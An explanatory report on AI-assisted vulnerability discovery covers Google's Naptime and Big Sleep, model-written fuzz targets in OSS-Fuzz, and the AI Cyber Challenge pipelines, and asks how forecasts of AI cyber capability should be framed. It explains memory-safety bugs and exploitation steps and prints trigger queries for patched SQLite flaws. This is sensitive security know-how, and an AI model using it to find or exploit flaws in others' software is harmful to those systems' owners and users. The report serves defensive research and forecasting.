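# Vulnerability-finding systems built around language models, and whether forecasts should track the system or the model

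## What is the difference between a language model and a system built around one?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. People do it by reading code, and for decades they have also written programs that do part of the work. Since about 2023, security teams have added large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to those programs. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Testing a guess about a piece of software requires running the software, so people have to write ordinary code around the model to do that. From 2024 on, systems of this kind found flaws in real software that its maintainers had not known about, while the models inside them showed modest hacking ability in tests. These results are compatible because they measure different things, but a forecaster of AI's ability in computer security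 has to choose which to follow.

### How a bug becomes a vulnerability

A bug is any mistake in a program. It becomes a vulnerability when an outsider can use it to make the program do something its owner would forbid. Many vulnerabilities are in parsers, the parts of a program that read files or network messages. For example, an image format might store a caption in every file, preceded by two bytes that give the caption's length. The programmer reserves 64 bytes of memory for the caption, but the parser copies in as many bytes as the length field specifies, without checking that they fit. Ordinary files cause no trouble, but an attacker can write 500 in the field and supply 500 bytes, so that the last 436 overwrite whatever is next in memory. Often the program just crashes. But if that memory holds the address of the code to run next, the attacker can replace the address and take over the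 program. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, was similar. The software sent back as many bytes as a message's length field specified, including memory that should have stayed private.

The fix is a single line that compares the length with 64, but finding where that line is missing is harder. Wireshark, a program that decodes network traffic, has about 4.9 million lines of code, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

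Static analysis searches the code without running it. A static analyser could trace the length from the file to the copying step and report that no check stands in between. The advantage is that such a result applies to all inputs at once. However, *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) explains that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is free of vulnerabilities, so practical tools approximate. They miss some flaws and raise false alarms, so somebody has to sort through their reports.

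A fuzzer runs the program instead. It takes a valid image file, changes some bytes, feeds the result to the parser, and repeats this an enormous number of times, usually keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the code. Eventually one of the changes puts a large number in the length field. To use a fuzzer, someone must write a fuzz target (also called a harness), a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the function under test. Code that no fuzz target reaches stays untested, and even code that has been reached can contain undetected bugs, since the same line can behave differently under other settings. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that a new fuzz target for cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, exposed a vulnerability in a function that already had a fuzz target.

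An overrun of a few bytes may also land on unused memory and do nothing visible. Sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into the program, can catch such an overrun. In the caption example, a sanitizer would stop the parser at the first byte past the 64th and print the kind of error and the line where it happened. The input that set off the sanitizer is then a proof of vulnerability, which Zhang and colleagues define as an input that triggers abnormal execution, such as a crash.

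Anyone can rerun a proof, which settles most disputes about whether a flaw is real, but not all. For example, one sanitizer report that Google published shows a crash inside Snappy, a compression library, where the program read memory it had already released. The fault was in the fuzz target, which had released the memory too early, not in Snappy. Systems that report flaws in bulk therefore need a validator, which confirms each finding before it counts. The simplest validator reruns the proof under a sanitizer, but this can pass a false finding, as the Snappy case shows.

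### Four ways to put a model to work

A language model can meet the caption bug in quite different circumstances.

| Configuration | What surrounds the model | What happens with the caption bug |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Nothing except the question | The model reads the parser's code and answers that it looks flawed, or doesn't |
| General agent loop | A command line, files and standard programs, with code that returns each result to the model | The model reads the code, builds the program, writes a file with an oversized caption and runs it |
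| Agent with security tools | The same, plus tools that designers prepared for the job, such as a debugger | The model pauses the parser in mid-copy and inspects the memory |
| Pipeline | Fuzzers and static analysers that search on their own, with validators behind them | A fuzzer may hit the bug before any model has read the file |

A model's scaffold is the code that runs it as an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Here, "bare model" means a model used with a single prompt or in a general agent loop, and "compound system" means an agent with security tools or a pipeline. Google's Big Sleep is an agent with security tools, and the entries in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, were pipelines. The added tools seem to matter. In its fuzzing work, Google found that models were more likely to reach a correct result when they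 could use a debugger interactively, though it published no figure for the difference.

The boundary between a bare model and a compound system is a convention based on who designed the workflow. A model that decides for itself to rebuild a parser with a sanitizer is still a bare model, but if engineers wired the sanitizer in beforehand and told the model when to use it, they built a compound system. The convention is slightly awkward because a command line on an ordinary Linux machine already gives a bare model access to debuggers and sanitizers, and a capable model could install a fuzzer itself.

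Nearly every evaluation also uses some scaffold. Evaluators choose the prompt, the number of attempts and when to stop the model, and they call the effort they put into such choices elicitation. Every score therefore reflects those choices as well as the model.

The wider literature has not agreed on a boundary either. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) credits the concept of "compound AI systems" to a February 2024 post by Matei Zaharia, Omar Khattab, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. Its own definition requires several distinct components, at least one of them a model, and some processing outside what the model learned in training. Even prompt engineering counts under that definition, because rewording a user's question is a processing step outside the model. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) use a narrower definition, which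 requires a modular architecture that joins language models to specialised external components. The broader definition is consistent, but it would classify almost every cyber evaluation as a test of a system and leave almost nothing to compare. Drawing the line at tools and workflows built specifically for security keeps a comparison possible.

### What counts as success

Configurations describe what is searching for vulnerabilities, and a second scale describes what it has achieved. A phrase such as "AI can find vulnerabilities" can refer to several different achievements, as well as several configurations.

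The lowest milestone is to reproduce a known flaw. An evaluator supplies an old version of a program, perhaps with a description of the flaw, and the system has to produce an input that triggers it. This test is easy to score but also easy to contaminate, because the flaw's public write-up may have been in the model's training data.

The next task is finding a planted flaw, or synthetic vulnerability, which organisers insert into real code. Because they know where the flaws are, they can count those a system missed as well as those it found. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of their flaws by hand to avoid contamination, though they modelled them on historical ones. Results on planted flaws don't show whether accidental bugs are equally easy to find.

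Finding a zero-day, an unknown flaw in real software, removes that doubt but raises another, because there is no complete list of the software's flaws to check against. A proof of vulnerability and a maintainer's agreement can establish that the flaw is real, but nobody can say how many others the system missed, and the find may be the only success in thousands of attempts. Finding many unknown flaws is therefore a separate milestone, at which the cost per find and the number of false reports start to matter, and both affect maintainers.

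The last milestone is a working exploit. In the caption example, this means choosing the 436 surplus bytes so that the program runs the attacker's instructions despite modern operating systems' defences. Causing a crash is only the start of that work. Ristea and colleagues place exploitation after detection in the life cycle of a vulnerability and rate it significantly more costly. However, later milestones are not always harder. Writing an exploit for a flaw that someone else has described can easily be less work than finding a new flaw in well-tested code.

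Much academic research falls short of all five milestones. Ristea and colleagues surveyed 87 highly cited papers that applied machine learning to vulnerability detection. Of these, 86% treated the task as yes-or-no classification, and 63% worked with one function at a time. A "yes" about a function doesn't include an input that triggers the flaw, so nobody can check it by running the code. Self-reported scores on the three most-used datasets showed no clear upward trend over the years. Differences in method make those scores hard to compare, and the scores are a poor guide to when any system would reach the milestones.

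### Machines found bugs before language models did

In 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated systems that could defend a network against attacks as fast as attackers launched them. DARPA (2014) announced a first group of more than 30 teams in June 2014. The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed at capture-the-flag, a staged hacking exercise, for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won, and DARPA (2016) reported that it would be the first machine to play in the human tournament at the DEF CON hacker convention. Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams in that tournament.

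The contest involved no language models. It ran on DECREE, a special operating system, and centred on attacking compiled programs, as Zhang and colleagues note in comparing it with the later AI Cyber Challenge. So the flaws were staged, and the environment was much simpler than that of real software. Within those limits, machines were already finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities in 2016.

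Plain fuzzing passed the "many unknown flaws in real software" rung of the ladder above years before anyone attached a language model to it. Google had found thousands of vulnerabilities and stability bugs by fuzzing components of its Chrome browser, according to the project page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. In December 2016 the company launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects with sanitizers switched on. Five months later the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects, and Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, counted over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the date of the latest count on the project page, the service had helped to identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

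The count includes some vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. In November 2024 Google reported 26 that came from fuzz targets a language model had written or improved, roughly one in 400 of the service's total at the time, which was just over 11,000. In Google's workflow, the model drafts a fuzz target, fixes compilation errors, and corrects mistakes that show up in a short trial run. The fuzzer then does the searching, and the model helps judge whether a crash is the project's fault. One of the 26 was a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades, and Google believed that no existing human-written target could have exposed it.

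Google credited language models with discovering the OpenSSL flaw, which seems generous. The model wrote the test code that let the fuzzer reach the flaw, and the fuzzer produced the input that crashed the program. But without the new test code, the fuzzer would presumably have kept missing the flaw. The find is decent evidence that the model could write test code for an unfamiliar project, and very weak evidence that it could have recognised the flaw by reading OpenSSL.

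In any pipeline, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the result. Zhang and colleagues found that one finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge used its language models only for auxiliary jobs, such as generating starting inputs for fuzzers, while another gave its models as much autonomy as it could. Equal scores from those two systems would have been evidence of very different model abilities. A pipeline's success alone is therefore not evidence of what its model can do. To learn what the model added, evaluators have to run the pipeline without it, or give the model the same target and only general tools.

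### Which date should a forecast predict?

Four configurations and five milestones make 20 combinations, each with its own date, and some of those dates may still be in the future. The question "When will AI find unknown flaws in important software?" could refer to several of these combinations. If a forecaster doesn't specify the configuration, two honest judges may choose dates that are years apart.

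A forecast predicts when a model or system will reach a milestone, and that model or system is called the forecasting unit. The unit could be a bare model under a fixed test, which allows comparison from one model to the next, or the best compound system anyone has built, which is closer to what attackers and defenders can use. The lead time is the number of months between a compound system first reaching a milestone and a bare model reaching the same one. The choice of unit would matter less if lead times were short and regular.

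There is some reason to expect bare models to follow compound systems. Schiestle and Imbrie collect cases in which developers absorbed part of a compound system into a model. Users once had to prompt language models to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to do so. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged them into a single network and beat AlphaGo 100 games to none, though the absorption was partial because it still ran a search procedure around that network. Schiestle and Imbrie suggest that the people who build compound systems could serve as early indicators of what frontier models will do later. But they chose their cases because the absorption had worked, and none of the cases concerns finding vulnerabilities. They also give no typical lead time, which a forecaster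 would need before using a compound system's date to predict a bare model's. For vulnerability finding, the forecaster would first have to establish when each kind of configuration reached each milestone, and then decide which configuration's date to predict.

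## How did Google's Big Sleep find a flaw that fuzzing had missed?

In October 2024 Google researchers reported a memory error in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs use. People had fuzzed SQLite for years, but a language model found this error while working inside Big Sleep, an agent with security tools. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and Project Zero, its vulnerability research team, had developed Big Sleep from an earlier Project Zero experiment called Naptime.

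### Naptime and the benchmark scores

Earlier in 2024, Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of language models' security abilities. In the buffer-overflow tests, a model had to write an input that overran a program's memory and made the program print a score it could not normally reach. In the advanced memory-corruption tests, the model had to crash a small generated program. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

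Glazunov and Brand (2024), two Project Zero researchers, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Each model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning or trying the string on the program first. Naptime, which Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023, followed five principles that removed most of these restrictions. The model should have room to reason, a way to interact with the program and correct its near misses, and the tools a human researcher would use. Software should verify its answers. The model should also make many independent attempts, because models were poor at pursuing several hypotheses within one attempt.

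Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser showed the source of any named function and the places that referred to it. A Python interpreter ran short scripts, which helped with exact arithmetic and building precise inputs. A debugger ran the target program, paused it at chosen lines and displayed values from its memory. Project Zero had compiled the program with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. The last tool, the reporter, let the model give up or claim success. If it claimed success, a separate controller, which served as Naptime's validator, checked whether the program had crashed.

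The scores below run from 0 to 1. With 20 attempts, a model gets credit for its best one.

| Test and model | Meta's published score | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
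| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Memory corruption without shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo | none | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption without shortcut, Gemini 1.5 Pro | none | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect score. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised its score only to 0.20, all of it partial credit for inputs of about the right length. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

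The memory-corruption results are less impressive than the rise from 0.24 to 0.76 in Project Zero's summary. GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.16, not 0.24. Project Zero doubled it to 0.32 just by adding AddressSanitizer to Meta's test, which made crashes more consistent but gave the model no extra help. The table's original-prompt scores for memory corruption include this change. Glazunov and Brand also noticed that some of the generated programs stopped on certain unexpected characters, so a model could crash them without finding the intended flaw. After they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

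On a single attempt at these corrected tests, Naptime made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo and slightly lowered the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that later found the SQLite flaw. Over repeated attempts, scores with the original prompt levelled off at around 0.32, while scores with Naptime kept rising, probably because a model that can investigate a program will try more varied ideas. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the successful one, and the controller did that automatically. Scores hadn't reached a ceiling even after 20 attempts. On the uncorrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when Project Zero let each attempt run for 32 steps instead of 16.

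So Meta's scores reflected its prompt at least as much as the models, and a forecast based on them would have started too low. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required security tools, because Glazunov and Brand didn't test a general agent loop, which would also have let the models reason and run the program. They were also modest about the practical value of their results. Each benchmark program was small, was certain to contain a flaw and took its input from the command line, whereas much of the work in real software is deciding where to look.

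### From an old commit to a crash

Big Sleep's researchers narrowed the search by using variant analysis, which starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones that they missed. Attackers do this too, and Google Project Zero had kept seeing exploits for variants of patched flaws. Project Zero also thought that then-current models were better suited to this task than to an open-ended search, because a known flaw gives them a concrete theory to test. The team chose SQLite after Team Atlanta, a contestant in the AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious flaw there earlier in 2024.

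The researchers collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to a program's code, and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent each commit's description and code changes, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large commit about queries on virtual tables, which behave like ordinary tables except that code supplies their rows. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` produces the numbers from 1 to 10. The model proposed that the commit might have left mistakes in how SQLite handles the conditions in a query's WHERE clause, the part that selects rows. After reading some of the relevant functions, it ran a modified version of the commit's own test case. This attempt failed because the test relied on an extension called TCL, which was missing from Big Sleep's copy of SQLite.

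The model worked out why the test had failed, searched the source code for virtual tables that were available, and picked `generate_series`. A few steps later it had a test case that crashed SQLite. In its report it reduced the trigger to one line:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The crash happened in a function called `seriesBestIndex`. For each condition in a query, SQLite gives this function the number of the column the condition concerns. Ordinary columns are numbered from 0 upwards, but ROWID, the row's internal number, is represented by −1, a sentinel value (a number that stands for a special case). The code that failed was written for three columns, numbered 1 to 3, and it subtracted 1 to get an array position from 0 to 2. For ROWID, the subtraction gives −2, so the function writes into the memory in front of the array. In Project Zero's tests, this overwrote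 half of a pointer (a stored memory address) that the function used again on its next pass, and the team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

But SQLite stopped before that write because its developers had included an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition is false. This one required the position to be between 0 and 2. The version of SQLite that people normally use leaves such checks out, but Project Zero had switched them on for Big Sleep. As soon as the bad value appeared, the assertion failed and SQLite printed the failed condition. Without the assertion, SQLite would have carried on with damaged memory, and the damage would have varied with the compiler and its settings.

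The error message also seems to have helped the model understand what it had found. Before the crash, it was vague about the mistake it was trying to trigger, and the bug it hit was slightly different from the one it had been looking for. It explained the role of −1 clearly only after the crash. Project Zero points out that human researchers often find one bug while looking for another. Still, the run is weak evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could have recognised the flaw by reading the code, and much better evidence that it could recover from a failed test and keep pursuing a vague suspicion until an existing check caught something.

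SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day it was reported, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The claim was limited to memory safety because, as ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported, Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other types of flaw. Google did not publish the number of commits and runs in the experiment, or what they cost, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the agent succeeded.

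### Why the fuzzers had missed it

Fuzzing missed the flaw partly because the fuzz target that OSS-Fuzz used for SQLite did not include `generate_series`. An alternative target contained an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. SQLite's developers had a configuration for running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program that Big Sleep examined, but few people appear to have used it.

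Project Zero used this configuration to check whether fuzzing would have found the flaw. The team first made sure that AFL's starting inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, roughly six days on a single processor core, AFL had not found the flaw. The team then made the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary words to the dictionary AFL uses to build inputs. The team concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if one of the starting inputs was very close to the query that caused the crash.

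AFL keeps inputs that reach new code, but that rule barely helps it find this flaw. A harmless condition on the table's `start` column runs the same lines as the condition on ROWID, and only the number passing through them differs. AFL therefore has no signal that one query is closer to a crash than another.

However, 150 CPU-hours is not much fuzzing. Google says that OSS-Fuzz had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on some of its projects. Project Zero also admitted that AFL is a poor choice for SQL, because most of its random changes break a query's grammar and SQLite rejects the result immediately. A fuzzer designed to write valid SQL would waste far fewer attempts. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. The comparison therefore shows that a general-purpose fuzzer would not have found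 this flaw easily, but it is little evidence of how well the best possible SQLite fuzzer would have done.

### Models that write fuzz targets

Google's other vulnerability project that autumn was its OSS-Fuzz work, in which a model wrote the fuzz targets and a fuzzer did the searching. Google (2024) counted 26 vulnerabilities found this way. The one in OpenSSL, CVE-2024-9143, let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. The Hacker News (2024) gave its severity as medium, 4.3 on the ten-point CVSS scale. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024 and OpenSSL published a fix a month later, so the two projects produced results within weeks of each other.

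The main strength of the OSS-Fuzz work was breadth. Model-written targets let fuzzers reach more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, the tested code grew from 77 lines to 5,434. This helps when no fuzzer has targeted the relevant code, which was part of the problem in SQLite too. But it would not have guided AFL's search any better once AFL reached that code. An agent that reads code and tests specific ideas has an advantage in guiding the search.

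All 26 finds used a Google model called code-bison, according to SC Media. It was older than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had one publicly reported find at the time. Ranking the two models by the number of flaws found would put code-bison far ahead, mainly because of the fuzzers and the number of projects they ran on.

### A search that began with a tip

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a second notable flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) described the flaw as critical and known only to attackers, and said the discovery was "based on intel" from Google's threat intelligence group. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

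A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw but couldn't identify it. The group passed these "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person doing the same job would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to find the vulnerability. Joyce was head of Google Threat Intelligence, so this remark is a useful hint that Big Sleep may have searched only the differences between two versions, which would be a far smaller task than searching all of SQLite.

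Google at least had reason to believe a flaw existed. This made the task more like a benchmark challenge, which, as Glazunov and Brand had noted, always contains a bug. The work was still useful, and possibly urgent. But a forecast should count it separately from finding an unknown flaw without a tip, and the public record doesn't show how much the two tasks differed in this case.

The flaw was an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. According to Techzine, a malicious query could use the flaw to make SQLite read beyond the end of an array. Techzine gave it a CVSS severity score of 7.2, which is rated high, one step below critical. SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw in late June with version 3.50.2.

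Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the indicators had been. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* observed that there seemed to be no reports of attackers ever exploiting an SQLite flaw in the wild, and that the US government's incomplete catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed none. This doesn't contradict Google, since a foiled attack would leave no such report. The existence of the flaw is well established, but the claim about a foiled attack depends on Google's word. Neither Walker nor Joyce named the model inside Big Sleep, so the find can't be matched to a particular model's test scores.

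### From single finds to a daily scan

On 4 August 2025 Google announced 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in widely used open-source programs, including a multimedia framework, an image converter and the Redis database, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Their possible impact ranged from low to high, and Google withheld the details until developers had fixed the flaws. A Google spokesperson told Dataconomy (2025) that the agent had found and reproduced every flaw without human intervention, but a human expert was involved before Google reported them. Big Sleep had now reached the milestone of finding many unknown flaws, by a loose reading. Its reliability is hard to judge without knowing how many candidates the experts rejected.

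By 2026 Google was routinely using Big Sleep on its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws, examined all new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours and in May stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. The post also reports that 1,072 security bugs were fixed in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That total should not be credited to Big Sleep, because Chrome's security team had built a separate agent early in 2026 and outside researchers were also sending in far more reports than before.

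In 2024, Project Zero thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would do at least as well as Big Sleep. Google has since published one direct comparison, *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which tested Big Sleep against Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for browsers' JavaScript engines. Both automatically searched new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. Fuzzilli ran continuously, while Big Sleep ran once a day with instructions to review new commits and write a test case for any bug it found.

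| What Groß counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice depending on what is counted. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned real configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were probably duplicates. The last row excludes duplicates and intended behaviour, and counts only reports that at least one fix refers to. Groß called the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. This is consistent with the Big Sleep team's view in 2024, which allowed for a tie with such a fuzzer. The comparison also covers only one target, V8, and a short period of six months.

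The two systems also differed in what they found, with only 25% of the reported vulnerabilities overlapping. This method tends to miss matches, however, and the overlap was about 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Even at 60%, a substantial share was within reach of only one of the two approaches, and Groß recommends that software makers use both. He gives no cost per bug for either system because Google had not tuned them for cost and had put much less work into making Big Sleep efficient than the other system.

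Some of Big Sleep's progress presumably came from newer models. In July 2026 Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model further trained for security work. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, report that it clearly beat Google's ordinary Flash models on a test the Big Sleep team had built from hard-to-find flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. In a separate test on V8, with the same number of runs for each model, it found 55 confirmed issues, compared with 47 for the ordinary version and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are Google's own tests of its own product, but they suggest that changing the model can change the results considerably even when the number of runs stays the same. The name Big Sleep has therefore covered a changing combination of models and tools, so the 2026 count can't be attributed simply to the 2024 system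 getting better with practice.

The V8 figures are the latest official count, and they cover one component of one product. A wider total is hard to get from public records. Google's threat intelligence researchers note that the standard vulnerability catalogue has no tag for flaws found by AI, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Companies that run software as an online service also often fix such flaws without requesting a catalogue number. A forecast based on counting AI-found vulnerabilities in the catalogue would therefore be too low.

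## How did the AI Cyber Challenge finalists combine fuzzers, static analysis and models?

Big Sleep's researchers chose SQLite because a contestant in the AI Cyber Challenge had already found a flaw there. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. DARPA asked each team for a "cyber reasoning system", its term for a fully autonomous system that finds and patches vulnerabilities. The contest is probably the best evidence about compound systems from this period, because seven systems searched the same software under the same spending limits, and the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted.

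### The semifinal and a missing value in SQLite

Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on altered versions of five programs: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, the build server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Together the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and they also found one flaw that nobody had planted.

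Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found that one in SQLite's text-search module. The module accepts settings in pairs, each a name followed by a value, such as `case_sensitive 1`. The code goes through the list two items at a time and assumes that a value follows every name. If a user leaves out the last value, the code reads one place beyond the end of the list. SQLite had filled that memory with zeros, so the code took zero as the address of the missing value, tried to read from it and crashed. Programmers call this a null-pointer dereference. One line of SQL causes it:

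`CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`

In Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, a team member admits that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. Atlantis also wrote a working patch in about 15 minutes, including builds and tests. The semifinal gave no points for real flaws, so the find didn't help the team qualify. But if a forecaster counts a simple crash, a compound system had found an unknown flaw in widely used software about two months before Big Sleep did. The team describes models and conventional program analysis working together but doesn't say which of them found the bug.

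### What the final tested

Each finalist received $2 million and had a year to improve its system. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, dates the scored round to 26 June 2025. DARPA announced the winners in August. The round lasted about 143 hours, and the rules banned human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits.

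The organisers sent out 53 challenges, up to eight at a time. Five came without a fuzz target and didn't count towards the score. The other 48 used 24 open-source projects written in C or Java and contained 63 planted flaws, according to Zhang and colleagues. In 16 of them, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the system received a code change and had to find flaws it introduced. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, which greatly narrowed the search, since a whole program may have hundreds of thousands of lines.

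The organisers also built the challenges on OSS-Fuzz projects, so every scored challenge came with build instructions and at least one working fuzz target. Fuzzers could therefore start almost immediately, and systems didn't need to write fuzz targets, a task for which Google had found models very useful.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a correct patch up to 6, with late submissions worth less. Systems could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static-analysis report was true, and could gain or lose up to 7 points depending on how well they grouped findings that belonged to the same flaw. The organisers multiplied each challenge's total by 1 − (1 − a)⁴, where a is the fraction of submissions that were correct. This takes off almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. A system that found many flaws but fixed few would score badly, so the final ranking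 is a poor measure of discovery.

### One bug in two pipelines

Five of the seven finalists ran two search pipelines side by side. In the fuzzing pipeline, a fuzzer searches for bugs and models help, mainly by writing seeds, the inputs the fuzzer starts from. In the model-led pipeline, models and static analysers pick out suspicious code, and then an agent tries to write an input that triggers a flaw there. Theori, a security company, finished third with its system, RoboDuck. The logs in Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) record a bug that shows how both pipelines work.

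The bug was in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program with about 500,000 lines of C. In the function that reads a client's description of its monitors, a subtraction can produce a number too large for 32 bits. Nobody had planted the bug, which RoboDuck found in a copy of FreeRDP from a practice round. FreeRDP's developers had since fixed it, but only after the organisers made their copy and after the model's training data ended.

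The fuzzing pipeline never found this bug, even though Theori ran libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer, on many cores for many hours across many tests, with seeds from OSS-Fuzz. To reach the monitor code, an input has to pass through several layers of a connection protocol, one of which checks for a particular identifier. Random changes rarely produce the right bytes in the right place, so almost every input presumably failed before reaching that code. Theori saw code in this part of FreeRDP run only when a model had written the input.

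Model-written seeds are meant for this kind of obstacle. Six finalists used them, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some asked a model at the start to read the fuzz target and work out the input format it required. When the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, some asked a model for inputs that would get past the blockage. The models usually wrote a Python script to generate the input instead of writing the input directly, probably because a script can calculate lengths and encode data exactly.

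The model-led pipeline started with Infer, a static analyser from Meta. Infer reported a possible integer overflow at the subtraction, giving the function and line but little explanation. This was a weak lead on its own, since Infer reports whatever it can't prove safe. Theori (2025) put Infer's false-positive rate in the company's workflow at around 99.9%. RoboDuck also had models read the code, either one function at a time or several files together, and added the bugs they suspected to the list.

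RoboDuck filtered its long list of mostly false reports in two steps because checking them all would be expensive. First, a model judged whether each report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and RoboDuck used the probability the model gave to each word as a score. This cost about $0.001 per report. An agent that could browse the source code then examined the top 20%, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, scoring costs $10 and the agent costs $1,000, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined every report. Even $1,000 is slightly more than the average model budget for one challenge, so RoboDuck also capped its spending on each task.

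For the FreeRDP bug, the agent that writes inputs first asked a helper agent about the suspicious code and which fuzz target could reach it. It then requested an input encoder, a Python function that packs chosen values into the format the fuzz target reads. Its early inputs failed. A debugging agent ran one, reported that FreeRDP had rejected it at the identifier check, and explained how to correct it. The input-writing agent had a proof of vulnerability after 40 minutes and about $4.25 in model fees.

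Theori picked this log as an example. RoboDuck had spotted the bug in several test runs but rarely triggered it, so the average cost per success would be higher than the $4.25 spent on this successful run. The log is still good evidence that an agent can get through a complicated input format that had stopped a fuzzer.

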